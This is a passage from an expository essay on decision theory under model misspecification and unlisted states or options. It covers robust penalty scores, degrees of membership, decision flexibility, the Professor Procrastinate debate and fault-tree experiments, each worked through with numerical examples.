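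A standard Bayesian handles ambiguity by averaging over the models, which assumes one of them is right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) observes that the theory's founding works mostly did not distinguish ambiguity from misspecification. It cites an experiment by Aydogan and colleagues (2023) as evidence that the distinction matters in practice.

### Penalising the worst case

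Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set Q of "structured" models, the ones a person has substantive reasons to take seriously. A government choosing a climate policy, for example, might use the existing climate models. She then scores each option by

score = min over p of { E_p[u] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

Here p can be any probability distribution over the listed states, E_p[u] is the option's expected utility under p, and c(p, q) is the distance from p to a structured model q, which is zero only if p and q are the same. So she evaluates the option at the worst probabilities, but adds a penalty for their distance from the nearest structured model. Distributions far from every structured model carry a large penalty, so they seldom determine the score.

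The most convenient distance is λ times the relative entropy, Σ p log(p/q), where λ is a positive number and a smaller λ means more fear of misspecification. With a single model q, we can work out the worst probabilities exactly. They are

p(s) = q(s) × exp(−u(s)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(s) × exp(−u(s)/λ).

This shifts probability towards the states where the option does badly. It also makes log(p/q) equal to −u/λ − log Z, so the penalty comes to −E_p[u] − λ log Z. Adding E_p[u] cancels the first term, and the score is

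−λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

For the gamble, this gives the following results.

| | Worst-case chance of losing | Expected utility at that chance | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of misspecification | 0.10 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| λ = 20 | 0.15 | 8.45 | 0.29 | 8.74 |
| λ = 5 | 0.45 | 5.49 | 2.04 | 7.53 |

The safe option scores 8 in every row, because changing the probabilities can't lower its score. She should therefore gamble if λ is 20 and choose the safe option if it is 5. The two options tie when λ is about 6.6.

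Suppose she also considers the rival model, in which her chance of winning is 0.85. If she trusted both models and prepared for the worse one, the gamble would score 8.5 and she would take it. If she had only the original model and set λ to 10, the gamble would score 8.41 and she would still take it. But with both models and λ at 10, the gamble scores 7.71, and she should play safe. Neither ambiguity nor fear of misspecification would have changed her choice on its own.

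### What the axioms settle

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion from axioms about two rankings. The first includes only the comparisons that hold under every structured model, so it leaves many pairs of options unranked. The second ranks every pair and determines what the person chooses. It must agree with the first wherever the first ranks a pair. When the first ranking leaves a sure thing and an uncertain option unranked, an axiom called caution requires her to take the sure thing. With λ at 10, the gamble is better under one of her two models and the safe option is better under the other, so she chooses the safe option.

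Together with some more technical axioms, this implies that she uses the criterion above with some distance c. The proof also shows that the theory has to weaken Savage's requirements, because if the incomplete ranking satisfied the usual independence axiom, which plays much the same role as the sure-thing principle, she would trust her models completely and judge each option only by the model that was worst for it.

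The axioms don't determine which distance she should use, and the choice can change her decision. With the Gini index, another distance that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues discuss, the score for one model is the expected utility minus the variance of utility divided by 2λ, as long as the gamble is not too spread out. The variance here is 9, so with λ = 5 the gamble scores 9 − 9/10 = 8.1 and beats the safe option, although it lost with relative entropy and the same λ. A value of λ therefore means little until she has chosen a distance and compared λ with the size of the stakes.

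### How much to fear

One way to choose λ is to decide how far from the model the truth could plausibly be. In *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018), if a person takes the worst case among all distributions within a fixed relative entropy of her model, λ is the multiplier on that limit. Limiting relative entropy and penalising it can still rank options differently. With a limit of 0.044, the chance of losing can rise to 0.2, so the gamble's worst expected utility is 8, the same as the safe option's. The matching λ is about 12.3, which gives the gamble a penalised score of 8.55, so the penalty method favours the gamble.

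Data can help set the limit. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) follows an earlier proposal by Hansen and Sargent to consider only alternatives that would be hard to tell apart from the model. Suppose our gambler has seen 20 earlier gambles of the same kind. With λ = 20, the worst-case chance of losing is about 0.15. A statistician using those 20 results to decide between 0.15 and the model's 0.10 would be wrong about 35 percent of the time, so the worst case is plausible. With λ = 5, the worst-case chance is 0.45, and the statistician would be wrong only 3 percent of the time. At the λ where the options tie, the statistician would be wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. The gambler would therefore prefer the safe option only if she worried about errors that her records could nearly rule out.

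*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) instead chooses the amount of robustness by testing how well the resulting decisions perform on data left out of the model. This works best when the decision resembles many earlier ones. For less familiar decisions, Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, a journal article with the same title as their chapter, recommend trying a range of penalties and looking at the worst-case probabilities each one implies. More people can judge whether a 45 percent chance of losing is worth worrying about than whether λ should be 5 or 20.

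Fear of misspecification can also respond to experience. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes a person who compares how well her best model fits past data with how well the best unrestricted distribution fits. Her concern, which corresponds to 1/λ, is the average shortfall in fit per period divided by a constant c.

In Lanzani's example, a bettor can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays nothing. The coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but she has only two models, which put the chance of heads at 90 percent and 40 percent. The 40 percent model fits better, so if she maximises expected utility she ends up betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. Under Lanzani's rule, the shortfall settles at about 0.081, and she stays out for good if c is below 0.2. If the 40 percent model were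 true, the shortfall would fall to zero and she would bet on tails, winning an average of 0.2 per toss. Someone who always judged each bet by the less favourable model would never bet.

Lanzani proves that a rule of this kind works in a fairly broad class of repeated decisions. In the long run, a person who uses it earns at least nearly as much as she could have guaranteed herself, and she loses almost nothing by using it if her models are nearly right. The result requires that c suit the decision and that the same model fit best whatever she does. The bettor would do better to look at her records and add a model with a 60 percent chance of heads. Robustness is more useful to someone who can see that her models fit badly but can't see how to fix them.

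### Coarse tables and missing states

The robust score depends on how spread out the results are, so coarsening can hide the spread that the score is meant to detect. At the bus stop, light traffic makes the bus worth 3 and heavy traffic makes it worth 0. With λ = 2 the bus scores 0.98, so the woman should walk, which is worth 1. If she merges the two columns into "the bus runs" and enters the average, 1.5, the bus scores 1.5 whatever λ is. To enter 0.98 instead, she would already have to know how much the results in the merged cell vary.

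Omission is a more serious problem. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives any probability to a state that has none in the model, so the minimum never includes such a state. The score therefore guards against wrong probabilities for the listed states but not against missing states. With λ = 5 and no column for a strike, the bus scores 1.28 and the woman takes it. The bus would score the same whether missing the appointment was worth −3 or −99. A small enough λ would make her walk, but only by exaggerating the chance of heavy traffic.

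The score changes abruptly once the strike has any probability above zero. Suppose she gives it one chance in a billion, and missing the appointment is worth −99. With λ = 5, the score of the bus falls from 1.28 to −0.79. The worst-case probability of a strike is then 0.34, from which she should conclude that λ = 5 is far too cautious a setting for stakes of this size. With λ = 50, a one-in-a-billion strike would make no visible difference to the score.

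Lanzani's results don't cover missing states either, because he assumes every model gives some probability to every outcome that can occur. Similarly, *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) assumes that a researcher has defined the quantity she wants to estimate so that it still makes sense under the errors she has in mind.

The general criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues is more flexible. One of their axioms says that the person is indifferent between two options that have the same results almost surely under every structured model. Without this axiom, the distance can be finite even for distributions that put probability on states with probability zero under every model. An example of such a distance is total variation, the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the penalty is K per unit of probability moved, the worst case moves probability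 from a state to the option's worst state whenever the difference in utility is more than K. The option's score is then its expected utility, with each state's utility capped at K above that of the worst state.

Suppose K is 4, and the woman lists a strike, worth −3, but gives it probability zero. No state can then count for more than 1, so the bus scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and she walks. If she doesn't list the strike, the worst state is heavy traffic, the cap is 4, and the bus scores 1.5. So this distance can protect her from a state she has wrongly ruled out, but not from one she has never thought of. It also gives great influence to any terrible state she lists. If a strike were worth −99, the bus would score −95, and listing an equally bad but far-fetched state, such as a meteor hitting the road, would have the same effect.

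### Degrees of membership

Dominitz and Manski think the trouble starts with having to decide whether a state is simply in or out. They propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in the list of possible states. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership need not add up to 1, so a person can raise one without lowering the others. They suggest three requirements for any rule of choice that uses them:

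- If one option does at least as well as another in every state with positive membership, and better in at least one, the rule must not rank it lower.
- Results in states with zero membership must not affect the choice.
- If the rule picks an option that would be best if a certain state were true, raising that state's membership must not make the rule switch to an option that would not be best there.

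They then test three familiar rules, after multiplying the welfare in each state by its degree of membership.

Adding up the weighted welfare meets all the requirements. But if the degrees of membership have a finite total, dividing by that total turns them into ordinary probabilities, and the rule becomes expected utility again.

Weighted minimax regret also passes, and it is a different rule. An option's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best listed option there, and the rule picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. At the bus stop, walking has a regret of 2 in light traffic. The bus has a regret of 1 in heavy traffic and 4 in a strike. If light and heavy traffic have full membership and a strike has membership m, the woman should take the bus as long as 4m is less than 2, so she should walk once m is above 0.5. (Regret also depends on which options are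 on the list.)

Weighted maximin picks the option whose worst weighted result is best. If all welfare is positive, a state with zero membership gives every option a worst result of 0, so all the options tie. The rule can also violate the last requirement. Suppose option A is worth 6 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while option B is worth 5 and 10. If state 1 has membership 0.5 and state 2 has membership 1, A's worst weighted result is 3 and B's is 2.5, so the rule picks A. Raising state 1's membership to 1 changes these to 4 and 5, so the rule switches to B, even though A is better in state 1.

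Dominitz and Manski illustrate this failure with negative welfare, but it can't happen if all welfare is negative, because raising a state's membership then makes its results worse instead of better. In that case, weighted maximin meets all three requirements. Its failures come from where one puts the zero of the welfare scale. Regret avoids this problem by measuring every result as a shortfall from the best.

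### The clinician's choice

Dominitz and Manski apply their rules to a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. Watching is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if he is ill. Treatment neutralises the disease but has side effects, so its value is the same either way. If that value is 0.8, the doctor should treat when the chance of illness is above 0.2.

Suppose she doesn't know the chance of illness, but thinks it could be 0.10, 0.15 or 0.40, with degrees of membership 1, 1 and 0.6. If she treats, her largest weighted regret is 0.10, which occurs if the chance is 0.10. If she watches, it is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, which occurs if the chance is 0.40. Minimax regret therefore favours treatment. Weighted welfare favours watching, because the weighted average chance of illness is about 0.19. The rules disagree because both low estimates reduce the average, but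 only the lower one determines the largest regret from treating. If she lowers the degree of membership for the 0.40 estimate from 0.6 to 0.4, both rules favour watching.

(To use the weighted average, the doctor has to rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The condition Dominitz and Manski print for this illustration omits the rescaling, and would favour watching even with full membership for all three estimates, when the average chance is 0.22.)

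A doctor who can't say how probable it is that 0.40 is right may not be able to give it a degree of membership either. Dominitz and Manski chose a neutral term because words such as "credible" had no agreed meaning, but this gives her little guidance. It may be best to interpret membership practically, so that a mistake in a state with a membership of 0.6 counts 60 percent as much as the same mistake in a state that is fully possible. Dominitz and Manski plan to find out whether people facing real decisions can use the idea.

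### Putting bounds on an unlisted state

Dominitz and Manski's proposal also allows a catch-all, which they call the residual state. To show why one might want it, they cite Cogley and Sargent (2005), who described the American central bank as averaging over three models of the economy from 1960 onwards. Two of those models did not yet exist at the end of 1959, so Cogley and Sargent gave each a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think these models belonged in a residual state at that time.

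Theorists of limited awareness would give such a state a probability and a utility. Dominitz and Manski instead give it a degree of membership and only set bounds on how much better one option could be than another if it were true. At the bus stop, the woman might judge that an unlisted problem would make walking better than the bus by between 1 and 4. Light and heavy traffic again have full membership, so across those two states the bus leads by 3 − 2 = 1 in total weighted welfare. If the residual state has membership r, the bus stays ahead as long as 4r is less than 1. Above r = 0.25, weighted welfare generally gives no definite answer, but minimax regret still favours the bus until 4r reaches 2, and walking after that.

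The result depends mostly on her judgement about the bounds. If an unlisted problem could favour either option by up to 4, minimax regret would favour the bus when r is below 0.5, and the options would tie when r is higher. The residual state can make her more cautious about the bus only if she has reason to think surprises will hurt the bus more than the other option.

Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle as favouring options with well-understood results over options open to unpleasant surprises. They suggest that in climate policy the safe option may be to cut emissions aggressively, since gradual cuts leave more room for surprises. The argument is plausible for the climate itself, but a full comparison would also need bounds on the economic harm a rapid transition could do.

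### Whether robust choice is too cautious

All these methods give bad possibilities extra weight, which can lower average utility. If the gambler's model is right, playing safe leaves her 1 unit of utility worse off on average. She gains from playing safe only if her true chance of winning is below 0.8. Hansen and Sargent themselves warn that concentrating on bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal times. They also deny that uncertainty always favours doing nothing, since waiting to learn more can do more harm than acting now.

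Part of the excess comes from the caution axiom, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show how to do without it. A person can calculate a robust score for each model and then average the scores instead of taking the lowest. With λ = 10, the gamble scored 8.41 under one model and 7.71 under the other. If she gives the models equal weight, the average is 8.06, and she gambles. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the weights as probabilities that each model is the closest to the truth, because she thinks none of the models is true.

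With a single model, the relative-entropy score ranks options exactly as expected utility would if the decision maker replaced each utility u with −exp(−u/λ), the curve for constant absolute risk aversion. Nobody could tell from one such choice whether she distrusted her model or disliked risk, so a sceptic could still object that robustness is only risk aversion. The difference appears over time, because a person who distrusts her model should become less cautious as its predictions hold up, as in Lanzani's theory.

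Lanzani finds some support for this in a study of taxes by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020). About 40 percent of people held beliefs that matched a simplified, linear version of the tax schedule, but 20 percent fewer acted on it. People who suspect that their picture of the tax system is too simple might well rely on it less. The study is therefore consistent with the theory, but people might also have had other reasons for not acting on their beliefs.

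### Keeping the chance to change course

A person can also protect herself by choosing an option that is easy to revise. Chávez and Shachter (1995), in *Decision Flexibility*, distinguish questions for a clairvoyant, who can say whether it will rain, from questions for a psychic, who can say whether anything strange will happen. They measure how well options perform under the first kind of uncertainty, hoping to learn something about the second.

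They use another version of the party problem, with payoffs in dollars.

| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 100 | 0 |
| Porch | 90 | 20 |
| Indoors | 40 | 50 |

If the chance of sun is 0.8, outdoors is the best option, with an expected value of $80 against $76 for the porch. Chávez and Shachter then suppose the host might learn something that moves the chance of sun to any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely. They define an option's brittleness as its average shortfall from the best option. The porch is the least brittle, at $7.29, compared with $12.29 for outdoors (they print $12.74) and $17.29 for indoors.

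This result is less informative than it looks. Minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average value, and averaging over every chance of sun from 0 to 1 gives the same result as assuming a chance of 0.5. The porch wins because the measure ignores the host's own estimate of 0.8. Choosing the porch is a reasonable hedge if she has little faith in that estimate, but it costs her $4 if the estimate is right.

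Their other example describes a more valuable kind of flexibility. The chance of sun is now 0.7, so committing to an outdoor party is worth $70. If the host plans for the porch instead, she can buy a forecast on the day for $1 and move the party for another $5. The forecast is right 90 percent of the time. She moves outdoors if it predicts sun and indoors if it predicts rain, and the plan is worth about $73 after costs. Expected utility theory recommends this plan without a special allowance for robustness.

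Being able to move the party would also help with some problems the host never listed, such as a wasps' nest in the garden. Chávez and Shachter call this a clue, not a guarantee. They imagine someone who plans a river crossing well enough to cope with a broken oar or a sudden storm, but whose boat then springs a leak.

Flexibility helps most when many different problems produce the same warning and call for the same response. If the woman at the bus stop sets out early enough to wait ten minutes and still have time to walk, she is protected against a strike, a breakdown or a closed road without having thought of any of them. She only has to notice that no bus has come. But leaving early is itself an option that she has to think of in time.

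## Does leaving out an option do the same harm as leaving out a state?

Under expected utility, leaving out an option and leaving out a state lead to different mistakes. The woman at the bus stop leaves a row out of her table if she never thinks of taking a taxi, and a column if she never thinks of a strike.

Suppose a taxi would be worth 2 to her whatever the traffic. Her table gives the bus 1.5 and walking 1. Adding the taxi changes neither figure, because an option's expected utility depends only on its own row and on the probabilities of the states. She takes the bus and loses the difference, 0.5. In general, the loss from missing options is

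(highest expected utility of any available option) − (highest expected utility of any listed option),

which is zero if none of the missing options beats the best one on the list.

A strike with a probability of 0.2 lowers the expected value of taking the bus to 0.6. If she overlooks the strike, she picks the worse of the two options she considered and gets less, on average, than she calculated. If she overlooks only the taxi, she still gets a bus ride worth 1.5.

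Leaving out an option can do just as much harm, though. With these numbers, she loses 0.4 by overlooking the strike and 0.5 by overlooking the taxi. The second mistake is also harder to notice. She will learn of the strike when no bus comes, but she may take the bus for years without learning that a taxi would have been better.

The ranking of the listed options is safe only if the missing option is an alternative to them. It may instead be something she could do later. Suppose she knows about the strike, and so plans to walk. She has overlooked that she could call a taxi from the bus stop if no bus came, which would make a strike worth 0 instead of −3. Waiting for the bus is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2, and she should wait. Leaving out the taxi made one of the numbers in her table wrong and so reversed the ranking, just as leaving out a state can.

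### Rules that compare options with each other

Expected utility scores each option separately, but some rules don't. Minimax regret, for example, compares each option with the best one listed in each state. If there are two states, adding an option C that is terrible in one and excellent in the other can therefore change whether A ranks above B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility at even odds | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
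|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 1 | not listed | 15 |

Without C, minimax regret picks B. Adding C raises the best result in state 2 from 9 to 12, so B's regret there rises to 7. A's largest regret is still 5, in state 1, so the rule switches from B to A, even though C itself isn't chosen. Expected utility at even odds picks B with or without C.

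The same switch would happen if C were worth anything between 10 and 24 in state 2. Above 24, the rule would pick C itself.

Someone who cares about regret could reply that this is correct, because if C is available, a person who picks B gives up 7 in state 2. But then she has to list even options she would never choose, and if she forgets one, she may choose wrongly between the others. Dominitz and Manski's weighted minimax regret has the same feature, so anyone who uses it has to be as careful about which options to include as about which states to include.

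Most of the other cautious rules avoid the problem. Maximin ranks each option by its worst result alone, so it picks B with or without C. The relative-entropy score also uses one row at a time. Chávez and Shachter's brittleness measure compares each option with the best one, but it averages the shortfalls. A new option adds the same amount to the average shortfall of every existing option, so their order stays the same.

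### How a new option splits the states

Options and states are less separate than they look in a decision table. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter describe states by how each option would turn out, as Karni and Vierø do. A model with *a* options and *c* consequences therefore needs at most *cᵃ* states. Four states are enough for a smoker who can continue or quit and cares only whether she gets cancer, although a biologist could distinguish many more, for example by how susceptible her lungs are to tar.

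In Heckerman and Shachter's medical example, a doctor can recommend a treatment or not, and the patient may or may not take it and may or may not recover. Each state assigns one of the four possible consequences to each of the doctor's two options, so there are 4² = 16 states. Heckerman and Shachter rule out the four in which the recommendation affects the patient's recovery without affecting whether he takes the treatment.

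In *States of nature and the nature of states*, Karni (2017) counts two descriptions of the world as one state if they give the same consequence for every option. The listed options therefore determine which distinctions between states are worth making. At the bus stop, whether heavy traffic is confined to the main road makes no difference to taking the bus or walking, but it matters if the options include a taxi that can use the back streets.

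Once she lists the taxi, the woman has to split the heavy-traffic column, perhaps into a probability of 0.3 for heavy traffic on the main road only and 0.2 for heavy traffic everywhere. The bus is worth 0 in both cases, so its total is still 1.5. Splitting a column this way doesn't change the ranking of the original options. But the film-goer in Steele and Stefánsson's example changed her probabilities when she split her states, and the woman might do the same. Thinking about back streets might make her reconsider how often traffic is heavy, and a long queue for taxis might make her think of a strike.

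A new option can also bring a new consequence to mind. Suppose thinking about the taxi reminds her that she sometimes gets travel-sick. If this happens only in taxis, she just has to split the old states. If it happens on buses too, her original table was already missing a state.

Karni applies his method to Savage's omelet. Inspecting the sixth egg in the bowl has two possible results, as does inspecting it in the saucer. Throwing it away has only one result that the cook can observe, so there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states. In two of them, the inspections would disagree. Savage's table has only two states because it assumes that the inspections are perfect, whereas Karni lets the cook decide whether they are.

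One drawback is that nobody can observe such a state completely. Karni's example is a patient who has surgery at one hospital and never learns how the same surgery would have gone at another. The more options the table contains, the less of the true state anyone can observe, and the harder it is to check the probabilities against records. Karni's method also starts with a list of "relevant" options and consequences, but he doesn't explain how to draw it up.

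### Options that hide a state

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, observes that philosophers have worked hard on how to rank options but have largely ignored what the options are. In one of his examples, Jane comes to a raging creek on a hike. She can ford it but seriously doubts that she can.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to ford a creek. She values getting across at 10, turning back at 3 and being swept away at −20, and she gives herself an even chance of getting across if she tries. If her table lists the option as "ford the creek", its value is 10, because being swept away doesn't count as fording and so the wording leaves out the state in which that would happen. If the table lists it as "try to ford the creek", its value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and she should turn back.

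Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives a similar example, in which someone finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" is the wrong description of the option even if the berry is a blueberry, because it removes the risk of poison from the calculation. A description can also be too vague, as "eat something" is when it doesn't distinguish the berry from a cracker in their bag.

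According to Schwarz, an option's description should contain nothing the person is unsure of, but should distinguish the option from everything else she could do. These demands can conflict. A marksman who adjusts his aim for the wind is choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. "Shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between them, and he couldn't recognise an exact description of any one of them. Schwarz's solution is to give the model "virtual" options, which stand for the available choices without describing them. This may work for a theory of how agents choose, but a person filling in a table needs descriptions she can understand.

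### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about whether an option is a bodily act, a decision or a long plan. Much of the debate concerns a character called Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original example to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed another version in 1986.

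A student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The second best is that he declines and the student asks someone else. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it, which is what would happen if he accepted.

Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0, and there is a 0.1 chance that he would write the review if he accepted. If his options are "accept" and "decline", accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and declining is worth 4, so he should decline. If his options are "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline", accepting and writing is worth 10, so he should accept. Neither list omits anything he could do about the request.

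Jeffrey's rule lets people merge states safely, but that result doesn't extend to merging options. The woman at the bus stop averages over light and heavy traffic, which she can't control, whereas Procrastinate averages over what he himself will do.

Actualists judge an option by what would actually follow from it, so they say he should decline. A friend who knew Procrastinate well would surely advise the same. Christopher Woodard adds a case in which only the person's own interests are at stake. A nervous flyer would benefit from a trip, but he would not board the plane if he bought a ticket, so it seems foolish for him to buy one.

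Possibilists say that Procrastinate should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. They assess whole courses of action, up to the end of a person's life, which resembles Savage's single choice of how to live. They object that actualism excuses people for their own faults. Under actualism, a murderer who would kill ten people tomorrow unless he killed one today would be obliged to kill one, although he could kill nobody. In reply to the point about the friend, the possibilist Fred Feldman compares the friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, since the best advice to give such a child may be false.

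Jackson and Pargetter accept both verdicts. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they distinguish how to evaluate options from which set of options to evaluate, and say that the right set depends on what one wants to know. On their view, Procrastinate ought to decline when the options are just "accept" and "decline", but ought to accept and write when choosing from the longer list.

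He can't do both, but they deny that he must therefore fail to do something he ought to do. Their explanation, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he ought to decline, and he would have done everything he ought.

Hedden replies that this doesn't help someone who has to decide based on what he believes now. Procrastinate believes he won't write the review, and writing it next week can't change what he believes today.

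Letting the verdict depend on which options are listed can also produce terrible advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and who would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If his options are "gamble" and "don't gamble", he ought to gamble. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that, given all three options, he ought to go to work. That is true, but someone who has only the two-option list can't tell that it is the wrong list.

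### Decisions, plans and movements

Hedden wants each person to have exactly one list of options, and he proposes that it contain the decisions she can make now. On one view of decisions that he discusses, nobody can decide to do something she believes she won't carry out. On that view, Procrastinate can't decide to accept and write, so he should decide to decline. Hedden adds that other people may still criticise Procrastinate, for instance for being weak-willed.

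Doug Portmore's view lies between actualism and possibilism. He argues in *What Are Our Options?* that the best option depends on how broadly or narrowly we construe the options, and that they should include only what a person can secure. Roughly, a person can secure a plan if she would carry it out given the right intentions now and attitudes it would be reasonable to have. So "accept and write" is one of Procrastinate's options if sincerely resolving today to write the review would ensure that he writes it, but not if he would put it off whatever he resolved. Critics object that Portmore's view, too, lets people escape obligations because of their bad character.

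Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* against Hedden's requirement that two people in the same mental state must have the same options. Anyone could have a mental duplicate who is about to be hit by a bus. The duplicate has no time to decide anything, so she has no options. Hedden's requirement would then imply that nobody has any options.

Koon would instead define an option as a complete combination of the smallest movements a person consciously controls, including mental ones. This also gives each person a single list, but Koon admits that it leads to "a dizzying proliferation of options", since setting off with the left foot and setting off with the right are different options. The number of states would grow even faster, since Heckerman and Shachter's formula allows 2²⁰ states, more than a million, with only 20 movements and two possible consequences.

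Most of this debate assumes that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do if he accepted. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think that freedom requires an open future. A decision table doesn't require such a fact, only a probability. With the values above, accepting is better than declining if the chance that he writes the review is more than 0.4.

For someone drawing up a table, Hedden's and Portmore's approach is the most useful. "Accept and write" belongs among the rows only if Procrastinate can settle now whether he will write. Otherwise, his future behaviour belongs among the columns, with a probability that may depend on what he does today. This also suggests an option missing from both lists, which is to accept and ask a colleague to check on him every day. If that raised the chance of a review to 0.6 and the nuisance had a value of −1, the option would be worth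 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, more than he gets by declining.

### Where the list of options comes from

Most views about states give less help with finding options. Savage's formal theory counts every function from states to consequences as an act, so in a sense it omits none, but it doesn't show which acts a person can perform. A small world can also pass his test without containing the best option. Its probabilities and utilities may all agree with the grand world's even if Jones has never considered buying a motorcycle.

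Hedden reports that Jeffrey and Lewis both defined options by what a person can make true. For Lewis, her options are the most detailed descriptions of her present action over which she has control. These definitions rule out things she can't do, but they don't help her think of the options she has.

Advocates of robust choice generally start from a given list of options, and Gigerenzer's simple rules are also for choosing from a given list. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* mentions the problem of "unconceived alternatives", but these are scientific theories nobody has thought of, so they are missing states.

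Theorists of limited awareness explain how a person's decision table should change after she discovers an option. They use a catch-all to prepare for surprises, but it works only for states. The woman at the bus stop can include "something else happens" in her calculation by giving it a probability and a utility, but she can't carry out "do something else" until she knows what it is.

The closest she can come is to stop and look for more options. Decision analysts can estimate the value of this search, as they did in the porch example, and compare it with the value of looking for more states.

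*Options as mentalia* (2026) tries to explain why options go missing. It defines options as mental representations of things a person could do and believes to be feasible, so nobody has more options than she can keep in mind. Economists, by contrast, often treat everything available as an option, so that someone choosing where to take a partner to dinner is choosing among all the restaurants in town.

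The definition makes it harder to describe the harm of overlooking a possible action. If the woman has never thought of taking a taxi, it isn't one of her options, so she chose her best option by taking the bus. To say that she lost 0.5, we still need the economists' wider sense of "option".

But the paper does distinguish two reasons for leaving out an option. A person may lack the information to imagine it, or she may imagine it and dismiss it as impossible for her. The paper's example is becoming a doctor. Someone who has never learned what the career involves may only need to be told about it, but if she knows about it and assumes that people like her can't become doctors, she needs a reason to change her view of herself. Experiments on how people generate options can test whether either kind of help works.

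## How well do people pick out what matters?

The best-known experiment on this question concerns states, not options. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. This one had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

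Some people saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Cars still failed for the same reasons, so the failures from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems". The table shows the average percentage people gave to "all other problems".

| Who judged, and what was missing | Full tree | Short tree: correct share | Short tree: actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or vandalism | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
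| Students; no battery, fuel system or other engine faults | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics; no starting system, ignition or vandalism | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

The correct share is calculated from the answers of the people who saw the full tree. In the first row, they assigned 39.0 percent of failures to the three branches that the other group couldn't see, and adding 7.8 percent gives 46.8 percent. The correct share therefore shows only whether the two groups' answers are consistent, because nobody checked it against repair records.

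Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, add that people judged the tree about equally complete when half of the causes were deleted. They say the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were about as insensitive to the deletions as everyone else. But the figures show that the mechanics did a little better. They moved 15.5 of the 38.1 points they should have, or 41 percent, while students with the same short tree moved only 16 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 29 mechanics took part and the student groups with short trees had fewer than 30 people each. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust enough.

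An error of this size can easily change a decision. Suppose that looking for a fault outside the listed branches takes a mechanic 3 units of time and effort, and is worth 10 units if the fault is there. If the probability that it is there is 14 percent, the search is worth 1.4 units on average, so he shouldn't look. If the probability is 46.8 percent, the search is worth 4.68 units, so he should.

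### Why "all other problems" gets too little

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when examples come easily to mind. A person who doesn't see the ignition on the tree may not think of it. The same tendency distorts judgements of familiar dangers. In another of their studies, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, but diseases actually killed about 15 times as many.

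Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two less damaging explanations. The first is ambiguity. A person may file a corroded battery cable under "battery" when the experimenter meant it to go under "starting system", so some failures never reach "all other problems". The second is credibility. A reader may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and so reasonably give little probability to anything left out. They varied how believable the tree's cover story was, and separately had people produce causes themselves.

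The credibility explanation would excuse the students more than it would excuse a modeller who has drawn up her own table, because a student can reasonably trust an expert's diagram.

### Dividing the same possibilities differently

People also respond to the number of branches. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer a general explanation. They think a person starts by giving every listed event the same probability, and then adjusts too little for what she knows. If a table has K states, a simple version of this is

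judged probability = w × (1/K) + (1 − w) × what she would say without the bias,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight she leaves on equal shares.

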